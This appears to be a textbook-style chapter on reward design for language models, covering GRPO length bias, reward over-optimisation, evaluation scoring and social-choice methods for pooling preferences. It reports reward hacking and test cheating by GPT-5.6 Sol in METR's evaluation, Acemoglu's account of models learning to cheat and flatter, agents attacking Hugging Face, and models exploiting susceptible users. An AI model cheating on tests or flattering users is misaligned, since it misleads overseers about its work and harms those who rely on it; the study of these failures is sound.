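Developers do not need a learned reward when a program can check the answer. In mathematics, for example, they can give 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that a common training method can still favor longer answers because of how it averages its signal.

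The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward Rᵢ with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

A positive Aᵢ makes the answer's tokens more likely, and a negative Aᵢ makes them less likely. GRPO divides Aᵢ by the number of tokens in the answer, so each token receives Aᵢ / lengthᵢ.

Suppose a model gives four answers to a question, two right and two wrong. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so Aᵢ is +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. Liu and colleagues propose a correction that uses Rᵢ − mean without the standard deviation and divides by the same constant for every answer, here 1,000.

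| Answer | Length in tokens | Signal per token, GRPO | Signal per token, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 100 | +0.010 | +0.0005 |
| Right, long | 1,000 | +0.001 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, short | 100 | −0.010 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −0.001 | −0.0005 |

Under GRPO, each token of the long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty that each token of the short one gets. Training therefore discourages short mistakes more than long ones, and the model's wrong answers tend to grow longer. Among right answers, the bias favours shorter ones. GRPO gives each answer equal weight, so each token of a long answer gets less weight, just as each member of a large group does in an average of group means. The correction gives every token of a wrong answer the same penalty, whatever the answer's length.

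Dividing by the standard deviation also implicitly weights the questions. If four of eight answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the division doubles the signal. If only one is right, or only one is wrong, the standard deviation is about 0.33 and the division triples it. In this example, very hard and very easy questions get about one and a half times the multiplier of evenly balanced ones, regardless of their importance.

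Probably nobody intended the length bias. Liu and colleagues checked five public code libraries that implement an older training method and found the division by length in all of them, although the method's published formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from an earlier stage of training, where every text has the same length and the division is harmless.

In their experiment with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, answers grew longer under both GRPO and the corrected version while the reward was improving. After the improvement slowed, answers kept growing only under GRPO. The corrected model also wrote much shorter wrong answers on test questions, with no loss of accuracy. The averaging may also explain some of the steady growth in answer length during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, which many people took as a sign of better reasoning.

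*RL in Name Only?* (2025) also traces the bias to wrong answers. In its experiments, a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote more than one trained only on right answers. But the bias doesn't explain every effect of training on wrong answers. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated its comparison of training on right and wrong answers with the corrected method and found the same trends in performance. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, teaches the correction among other fixes. The correction doesn't make a model concise, because a right answer still earns 1 point at any length, so a developer who wants short answers has to build that preference into the reward.

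### Measuring when a proxy stops helping

Extra length may improve an answer up to a point and then make it worse. Finding such a point for a learned reward would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true objective. They used this model to label pairs of answers, trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimised language models against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

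They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far a model's answers have drifted from the starting model's:

KL = average of log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model),

taken over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

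- choosing the best of n answers: d·(α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·log d)

Here α describes how quickly the true objective improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation then reduces it. For the first method, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration.

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
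|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 10 million | 3.89 | 0.86 |

The proxy score rises in every row because the highest score in a larger set of answers is higher on average. A developer who tracked only the proxy score would not see that the gold score began to fall after about 1,400 answers.

Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data raised the gold score that optimisation could reach. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but reached its peak gold score at nearly the same distance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not improve the gold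 score at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

They use length to explain why the curve can turn down. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, where the pattern no longer holds. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, in which models wrote very long answers when a short one would have been preferable. (Under simple assumptions, random noise in the proxy can shrink the real gain but cannot reverse it.)

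The curves don't show mistakes in the gold model. If that model overvalues long answers, as reward models trained on people's choices often do, extra length appears in the curves as a real improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap between the labels and what people want.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the over-optimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the true objective. Correcting for length changed how good the answers were at a given distance from the starting model, but it did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Length is therefore probably one of several features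 that these methods exploit.

### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons, K the allowed KL divergence, σ the spread in the true quality of answers and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question, then

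gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The formula comes from the problem of picking the best of m answers. If answer quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best answer is on average about σ·√(2·log m) better than a typical one, for large m. Finding the best of a larger set requires more comparisons, and 300,000 comparisons would cover every pair among only about 774 answers.

The smaller of K (the allowed KL divergence) and log M (where M is the number of comparisons) limits the gain. Once K exceeds log M, raising it further without collecting more data brings no further guaranteed improvement and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. If the gain followed √log M exactly, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 40 per cent.

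Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data over that range, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score. Log M, which grows somewhat faster, explained 99.0 per cent, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. With noisy labels, log M fitted that proxy slightly better. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, √log M was significantly better. The experiments are strong evidence that returns to more data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact curve. The researchers also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model, and didn't use human preferences.

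### More code and more to review

A company can reward its programmers for volume much as a reward model favours long answers. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

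The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. A more cautious estimate, based on comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI use multiplied output by about 1.46. Developers chose when and how heavily to use the tools, so the exact effect is uncertain.

The researchers also checked whether people were gaming the target. If developers had split their work into smaller pieces, pull requests would have shrunk, but their median size rose from 35 to 61 lines, which is good evidence against deliberate splitting. The increase is weaker evidence of more useful work, because AI tools can write more lines than a task needs. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues also point out that none of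 their checks measures what the added code accomplishes.

Reviewers took on much of the extra work, and their load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers also left written comments on a smaller share of changes. The target implicitly gave this reviewing zero weight. Merged changes were not reversed more often, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but reversals would not reveal code that works today and is hard to maintain later.

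A pull request is an intermediate step toward a finished product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who concluded that AI tools can make software developers substantially more productive but that the gain doesn't necessarily carry through to final outcomes. A manager who rewarded the number of pull requests could record a large gain even if users got little more from the product.

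### One model with three time horizons

Even a count of finished tasks depends on what qualifies as finished. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, faced this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). On its usual testing setup, METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated. R&D World gives the three resulting time-horizon estimates.

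| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

The rule for handling cheating affects the underlying success rate. Suppose a model solves four tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if the evaluator drops the tasks it cheated on, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Dropping runs changes which tasks make up the average, much as leaving out missing people changes average consumption. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in METR's case it also removed data from some of the most informative tasks.

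METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capability. The lowest is the safest guide to what the model did within the rules, but it may understate what the model could do, because it might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on. A training process that rewarded only passing the final check would count undetected cheating as success. The highest figure shows how far such a score can rise above honest performance.

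### Narrower tasks and simpler metrics

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) argues that companies teach models to cheat, flatter and sound overconfident by using reinforcement learning to optimise imperfect measures such as user approval, task completion and benchmark scores. He suspects that habits learned for one measure distort the model's behaviour elsewhere, because companies retrain the whole model for each new kind of task. He cites the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, whose reasoning logs included the words "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." He proposes simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined fields such as legal work.

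One argument for simpler metrics is that a check for the correct final answer in mathematics is much harder to game than a reward model. Liu and colleagues use such a check partly because it stays accurate when the language model's answers change, while a learned reward may not.

But a simple metric can still be easy to game. Few measures are simpler than length, and models readily wrote longer answers when doing so brought a higher reward. METR's tasks were confined to software and had clear tests of success, yet GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on them often enough to make its score unusable. Simple metrics also leave things out. The developers in the study by He and colleagues seem to have met their target mostly through real coding, but the target omitted the burden on reviewers. GRPO's averaging introduced a bias even when the check for correct answers was sound.

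Simplicity does make such faults easier to find. Anyone can ask what a count of pull requests omits, but detecting a reward model's preference for length takes experiments. Acemoglu's case for narrower models instead concerns how far the damage spreads. A legal model trained on a bad metric may give bad legal advice, but its training can't corrupt a separate model that writes code. The metric would be no better, though, and the harm would still fall on people who rely on the legal model. Acemoglu describes his explanation of how distortion spreads within a single model as a suspicion, which he says is impossible to confirm because these models are so complex. One test would be to train two copies of a model on the same legal metric, one from a general starting point and one restricted to legal work, and compare how often each cheats.

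## Pooled preference comparisons in language-model training

Raters may all prefer long answers, but they disagree on many questions, and a single reward model gives each answer only one score. The training formula contains a rule for settling these disagreements, though developers rarely write one down. That rule can favour an answer that leaves users worse off on average.

### What the Bradley–Terry formula does with disagreement

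The RLHF formula that turns rewards into choice probabilities is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It depends only on the gap between two rewards, so a shorter way to write it is

P(A over B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)),

where R is the reward. Developers pool everyone's comparisons and choose the rewards that make the pooled results most likely. With only two answers, the gap in reward comes out as log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of comparisons that A wins.

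Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer A by 3 units of utility and 40 per cent prefer B by 6. Each user's choices follow the same formula, with that user's utilities in place of the rewards, and everyone supplies the same number of comparisons.

| | A's utility minus B's | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group (60%) | +3 | 95.3% |
| Smaller group (40%) | −6 | 0.2% |
| All users | −0.6 | 57.3% |

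B's average utility is 0.6 units higher than A's, but A wins about 57 per cent of the comparisons and its reward is about 0.29 higher. If the language model maximises that reward without constraint, it will always give A.

The problem is that σ flattens as preferences get stronger. A preference of 3 units already moves a user's choices 45 percentage points away from an even split, and doubling it to 6 adds less than 5 more. The smaller group feels twice as strongly, but this has little effect on its comparisons. If all the differences were a tenth as large, σ would be nearly straight over the relevant range, and B would win 51 per cent of the comparisons.

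Each group's implied weight is its share of the comparisons, which may differ from its share of users. If the smaller group supplied half the comparisons, B would win.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give a more realistic example in *Distributional Preference Learning*. A company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These high-income customers slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users but badly hurts the students who need the money.

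### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

With more than two answers, pooled training ranks them as a Borda count does. In this voting rule, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival that a voter places below it. Dividing a candidate's points by the number of voters times the number of rivals gives its average win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards put answers in the same order as these win rates.

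A short argument shows why. At the best fit, the total number of wins that the formula predicts for each answer equals the number it actually has:

Σ_b σ(R(a) − R(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b), for every answer a,

where p(a, b) is the share of comparisons in which a beats b. The left side rises with R(a), so an answer with a higher reward must also have more wins. (The published proof adds a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees that a best fit exists.)

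The theorem assumes unlimited data, answer pairs that come up equally often, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the result describes the direction in which pooling tends to shift rankings but may not predict every ranking.

An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers are in the data. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes.

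| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

When only A and B are compared, A's reward is higher by about 0.41. Adding C, which everyone thinks is worse than B, puts B ahead by about 0.3, although nobody's preference between A and B has changed. A developer who samples many weak variants of one answer can therefore accidentally raise that answer's reward. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes earlier work that reweights the Bradley–Terry loss so that near-copies of an answer do not distort the result.

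In terms of utility, a Borda count ranks all the answers by each person's utilities, then averages each answer's percentile across people. This puts everyone on the same scale from 0 to 100, which settles how to compare one person's gain with another's, a question Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. It also reduces the influence of extreme likes and dislikes, because a percentile depends only on the order of the answers.

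Pooled training ranks answers by average utility when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, as ordinary rating errors might. It can rank them incorrectly when one group cares far more about some answers than about others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous, error-free comparisons, even with unlimited data.

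### Two axioms that linear reward models can violate

Voting theorists judge rules by axioms, which are conditions that any acceptable rule should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices on all pairs form one ranking, the rewards should produce that ranking whenever the reward model can.

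In the three-answer example, the Borda count violates the second axiom, because it ranks the answers B, A, C while the majority ranking is A, B, C. The Borda ranking still satisfies Pareto optimality, since everyone prefers B to C and B ranks above C.

Ge and colleagues show that even this guarantee fails when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer. They prove that training with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with a wide class of other convex losses, can violate both axioms. A linear model has only one coefficient for each feature, so a coefficient that reduces the loss on many disputed pairs can reverse the ranking of a pair on which everyone agrees.

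Linear rules that use only the majority preference on each pair of answers restore majority consistency, but all of them violate Pareto optimality in some cases. Ge and colleagues therefore propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers only the answers that a linear reward could put there without overruling a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most other answers by majority vote. This rule satisfies both axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that also handles incomplete and circular preferences and violates the axioms less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model.

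It is hard to say how much this matters for a large language model. Its reward model often ends in a linear layer, but training also changes the features that feed into that layer, and the theorem assumes those features are fixed. The theorem also shows only that violations can occur, so they may be rare.

### Distortion: how much average utility is lost

An axiom is either satisfied or violated, so it says nothing about how much harm a bad ranking does. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the harm in lost utility:

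distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model.

A method's distortion is measured in the population where it is largest, and the best possible value is 1. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each user prefers x to y with probability σ(β·(u(x) − u(y))), where β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more.

The 60/40 example fits this scale with β = 6. The larger group values A at 0.5 and B at 0, and the smaller group values A at 0 and B at 1. The averages are 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so always giving A has a distortion of 1.33 in this population.

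Some loss is unavoidable, because very different populations can produce the same comparisons. Keep β at 6 and suppose that 23 per cent of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The other 77 per cent value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every comparison then comes out almost exactly even. The special answer is worth 0.23 on average and the others about 0.08, but the data give no hint which answer is special. When each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

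(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 3.01 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 |

The guarantee gets worse as raters become more reliable, because a rater who always picks the better answer shows only which one is better, not by how much. When a rater hesitates between two answers, that hesitation shows the difference is small.

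Gölz and colleagues then compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024. Nash learning treats training as a game between two players instead of fitting a reward. Each player chooses a mixture of answers, and its payoff is how much more often its answers win than lose. The method looks for a mixture that no other mixture beats on average. If answer A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, all by equal margins, it gives each answer a third of the time.

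| | No limit on drift from the starting model | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without bound |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

(The approximate values hold for large β. "Without bound" applies when the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently of each other.)

Nash learning therefore matches the best possible guarantee, no matter how developers sample the pairs. RLHF does worse partly because its rewards depend on the rival answers in the comparisons, as C showed, and the model may not tend to write those answers. Direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF. The results are also relevant to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fit a single Bradley–Terry model to the votes of people with very different needs.

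Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion about RLHF in a newer paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They study the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model gives before RLHF. If developers draw both answers in each pair independently from that starting model and clip extreme rewards before training on them, distortion grows only in proportion to β. This is the same order of growth as for Nash learning, though the constant may be larger. Developers who already use RLHF can make both changes more easily than they can replace the method.

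These bounds all describe the worst possible population. They are a good reason to choose one method over another when both require similar resources, but they don't give a good estimate of how much a typical chatbot loses. Nash learning doesn't help in the 60/40 example because A wins most of the comparisons, so it also always gives A.

### What the remedies would do in the example

Other remedies require the developer to know more about the users. The table shows what several rules would choose in the 60/40 example if each group's less preferred answer is assigned a value of 0.

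| Rule | Answer given | Larger group | Smaller group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled RLHF or Nash learning | Always A | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Highest average utility | Always B | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Highest utility for the worst-off group | A two-thirds of the time | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Nobody worse off than with a coin flip | A half the time | 1.5 | 3 | 2.1 |
| A separate answer for each group | A or B, as the group prefers | 3 | 6 | 4.2 |

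### Maximising the worst group's reward

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) fits a reward model for each group and trains the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' average rewards. If nobody has recorded the groups, the method infers them by assigning each rater to the reward model that best explains that rater's choices, refitting each model on the raters assigned to it, and repeating until the assignments stop changing. The developer chooses the number of groups beforehand.

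In a small test with GPT-2, 80 per cent of the comparisons favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20 per cent favoured short ones. When trained on a single reward, the model wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short. When trained with MaxMin-RLHF, it wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

The larger test used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. When two groups supplied equal amounts of data, a single reward model correctly predicted 67 per cent of the first group's choices and 70 per cent of the second's. With ten times as many users in the first group, these figures were 72 and 42 per cent, so its predictions for the minority were worse than guessing. The next table shows how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's, first for the group that was larger in the uneven split and then for the smaller one.

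| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, even split | Single reward, 10:1 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| P3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The middle column is the fairer comparison for MaxMin-RLHF, whose own users seem to have come evenly from the two groups, although the last column makes the method look best. Compared with the middle column, the second group gains 8 points in one case and 2 to 3 in the others, on only 50 test prompts. The method sorted every simulated user into the right group after four rounds, which is encouraging, but real people rarely follow one of two written descriptions.

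Comparisons also don't show which group is worst off. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards doesn't change the formula's predicted choices, but it can change which group has the lowest reward. The table above counts each group's less preferred answer as 0. If the preferred answer counts as 0 instead, the larger group gets 0 from A and −3 from B, and the smaller group gets −6 from A and 0 from B. The worst-group rule then gives A only a third of the time. Both versions fit the data equally well, so the developer has to choose a baseline for each group, such as the utility of the original model's answers.

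The rule also doesn't always favour minorities. *MPO* (2025) relates the worst-group objective to a weighted sum of rewards with the least favourable weights. In the 60/40 example, those weights are two-thirds for the larger group and one-third for the smaller. The larger group's weight exceeds its 60% share of users because it has less to gain from either answer.

### Guarantees for overlapping groups

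Many chatbots keep settings and memories for each account, so they can give different answers to different people. When groups don't overlap, a developer can run Nash learning once for each group. But a user may be a woman, a parent and a coffee expert, and can receive only one answer. With ten overlapping groups, treating every combination as its own group would require up to 1,024 separate runs, most with very little data.

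*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) proposes a way around this. Its algorithm keeps a "specialist" for each group, made up of a weight and a mixture of answers. A user's answer comes from the weighted average of the specialists for all the groups they belong to. After each comparison, the algorithm updates only those specialists.

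With enough data, the distortion within every named group is no higher than the bound that Nash learning achieves for the whole population. If the members of a group share a favourite answer, and the limit on drift allows the model to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. The amount of data needed depends little on the number of groups but heavily on their size. The algorithm needs roughly a hundred times as many comparisons to reach the same error for a group with 1 per cent of the users as for the whole population.

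Brodkey and colleagues tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six groups based on traits such as age, expertise and having children. The algorithm saw one comparison per person, simulated from the ratings, and the researchers used other people's ratings to measure utility. In a second test, a language model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 kinds of people.

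| Method | Worst group's distortion, coffee | Worst group's distortion, sky question |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance for every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, Nash learning raised average welfare compared with choosing at random, but lowered it for several groups. A guarantee for the whole population can therefore hold even when a particular group is worse off than if nobody had trained the model.

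These results used error-free choices, for which the theory guarantees nothing, but the advantage remained when the choices were moderately noisy. The researchers chose the coffee groups partly by judgement and had already seen some of the data, so they describe both studies as exploratory. Four coffees are also much easier to handle than the countless answers a language model could write.

### Average welfare with limits on harm

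Some decisions can't vary from user to user, because they affect several people at once. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues show how to maximise average welfare in such cases while limiting the harm to any person or group.

They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, with a list of personal weights θₙ. For each question z, let α_z be the difference in features between the two options and q_z the model's chance of choosing the first. They define the model's impact as

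ψ = average over all questions of α_z · (q_z − 1/2).

Person n's gain compared with a coin flip is then θₙ · ψ. A complicated model reduces to one short list of numbers, and each person's welfare is a weighted sum of those numbers. Because mixtures of achievable impacts are also achievable, finding the best impact is a linear optimisation problem. A limit on harm adds one more inequality, θₙ · ψ ≥ b, where b is the lowest welfare the designer will accept for that person. A limit on a group's average welfare takes the same form.

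In the 60/40 example, always giving B leaves each member of the larger group 1.5 units worse off than a coin flip and each member of the smaller group 3 units better off. If b is zero for everyone, the only permitted choice is the coin flip. The limit has the same effect as raising the larger group's weight from 0.6 to 0.8, the point at which A and B tie. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in general, each limit that binds acts as extra weight for the person it protects.

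The conflict is less severe when many questions are considered together. Suppose that on a second, equally common question, the larger group prefers answer E by 4 units and the smaller group prefers F by 1. Compared with flipping a coin on each question, always giving B and E changes the larger group's total by −1.5 + 2 = +0.5 and the smaller group's by 3 − 0.5 = +2.5. Both groups gain, and average utility is as high as it can be.

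The researchers applied the method to people's choices about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems from the Moral Machine project, and language-model answers. Their findings differed by topic.

- For kidneys and food, people mostly agreed on what should count and differed in how strongly they felt.
- For trolley problems and language-model answers, people often wanted opposite things.
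- For language-model answers, with 2,387 raters, some people did worse than with a coin flip under both pooled RLHF and the rule that maximises average welfare. Limits on harm prevented this but lowered the average, and the cost came from a small number of people whose limits were binding.

The few people whose limits bind might be a vulnerable minority, or they might want something nearly everyone else finds objectionable, and the method treats both cases alike. It also needs a good estimate of each person's preferences and of the questions the model will face. The researchers described each option by 5 to 20 features, and the method does not protect anything those features leave out.

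### Who defines the groups, and what if nobody knows them

Every method in this section gives someone power over the weights. In pooled RLHF, that is whoever recruits the raters. In MaxMin-RLHF, the developer chooses the number of groups, and clustering determines who belongs to each. Brodkey and colleagues' method needs a list of groups before training begins and each user's membership during both training and use, so an unlisted group has no guarantee of its own. Wojtowicz and colleagues' method doesn't require groups, but the designer sets each person's weight and limit on harm. They call who should make these choices a governance question and don't try to answer it.

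When the data don't show who made each comparison, the available methods are weaker. Clustering needs several comparisons from each rater and a way to tell that they came from the same person. With one anonymous comparison per person, the two groups in the 60/40 example look the same as a single population that prefers A 57 per cent of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest predicting a range of scores for each answer rather than a single score. A wide range is a sign to the developer that people disagree or that something relevant is missing from the data. The researchers tested this on a public data set in which some raters had judged how helpful an answer was and others how harmless, without giving the reward model each rater's criterion. The method detected the hidden disagreement, as the answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in the helpfulness ratings and 0.77 in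 the harmlessness ratings, but only 0.53 when they mixed the two.

A developer can also rank answers by the low end of their range, which penalises an answer that some raters would strongly dislike. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, the ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time. The best cautious version did so 13 per cent of the time and was only 2 points less accurate at judging helpfulness. This is a little like distributionally robust optimisation, which also protects groups without identifying them. But the hidden difference in this test was between two sets of instructions. Differences between people may be much harder to detect, and the low end of the range could reflect a prejudice as easily as a serious need.

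### How people can misreport

A rater who knows that the developer uses a Borda count may do better by lying. In the three-answer example, B wins with an average win rate of 70 per cent, although 60 per cent of raters prefer A. If this whole majority falsely claims to prefer C to B, B's win rate falls to 40 per cent, A's stays at 60, and A wins. The lie also raises C, which nobody ranks first, to 50 per cent. A would still win if just over a third of the majority lied.

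Paid raters usually don't know which other answers are being compared, and they have little reason to coordinate. The risk of manipulation seems greater when a company trains on public votes, especially if an organised group cares about particular topics.

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about RLHF because they assume the model uses its rewards differently. If the model picks answers with the probabilities that the fitted rewards imply, and the training questions match those it is asked in use, then everyone's expected welfare is the same as if a randomly drawn rater had answered each question. When raters make no errors, nobody can gain by lying under this rule, since a false vote can only make the answer to that question worse for the rater who casts it.

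In the original 60/40 example, this model would give A 57 per cent of the time, for an average utility of about 2.06, compared with 1.8 from always giving A. Maximising the fitted reward removes both advantages, because the answer with the higher reward is always chosen, however small its lead, and people can gain by misreporting their preferences. The drift penalty usually keeps RLHF between these two cases.

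Choosing a random person's preferred option protects against lying but ignores how strongly people feel. The resulting loss has no upper limit when a small group has a great deal at stake and nearly everyone else mildly disagrees, though it was limited on the four data sets. Rules that respond to strength of feeling are vulnerable to exaggeration. Under a limit on harm, for example, someone who overstates a loss may receive extra weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe work by Kleine Buening and colleagues, who assume that raters manipulate their comparisons and combine separately fitted estimates by a median, so that one extreme report has less influence. This method only approximately removes the incentive to lie.

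### Pooling or personalisation

Pooling makes most sense when a question has a right answer. If raters disagree because some made mistakes, combining their judgements cancels some of the errors, whereas a separate reward for each rater would preserve them. In the sky study, two of the six answers were factually wrong, and giving a user one of those answers does not serve them well even if they like it.

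Pooling also limits the influence of people with the most extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous, and a percentile scale stops anyone from gaining influence by caring without limit. But the scale also hides serious needs, such as those of students who depend on a Pell Grant. Pooling needs no personal data, which also means no one can check afterwards which group lost.

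The argument for personalisation is that it can raise average utility. In the 60/40 example, giving each group its preferred answer yields an average utility of 4.2, while the best single answer yields 2.4. No weighting scheme can match 4.2, because every weighting still gives everyone the same answer. The gain is real when an answer affects only the person who asked, as with tone, length or the level of an explanation.

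Personalizing the reward is more doubtful in other cases. A kidney can go to only one patient, and a user who wants help harming somebody should not get it just because they prefer it. Personal reward models also need many comparisons from each user, although researchers have reduced the number by sharing features between users or grouping similar ones. A model that can tell which user's approval it is trained to win can also exploit that user, as happened to susceptible users in simulations by Williams and colleagues.

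A developer can combine the two approaches by pooling judgements about facts and about harm to others, and personalising only within the limits those judgements set. The college chatbot, for example, could mention the Pell Grant once to every applicant and give details only to those who might qualify. The developer would still need to know or ask about family income, and some of the students who would gain most might prefer not to say.

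## General results on proxies under optimisation

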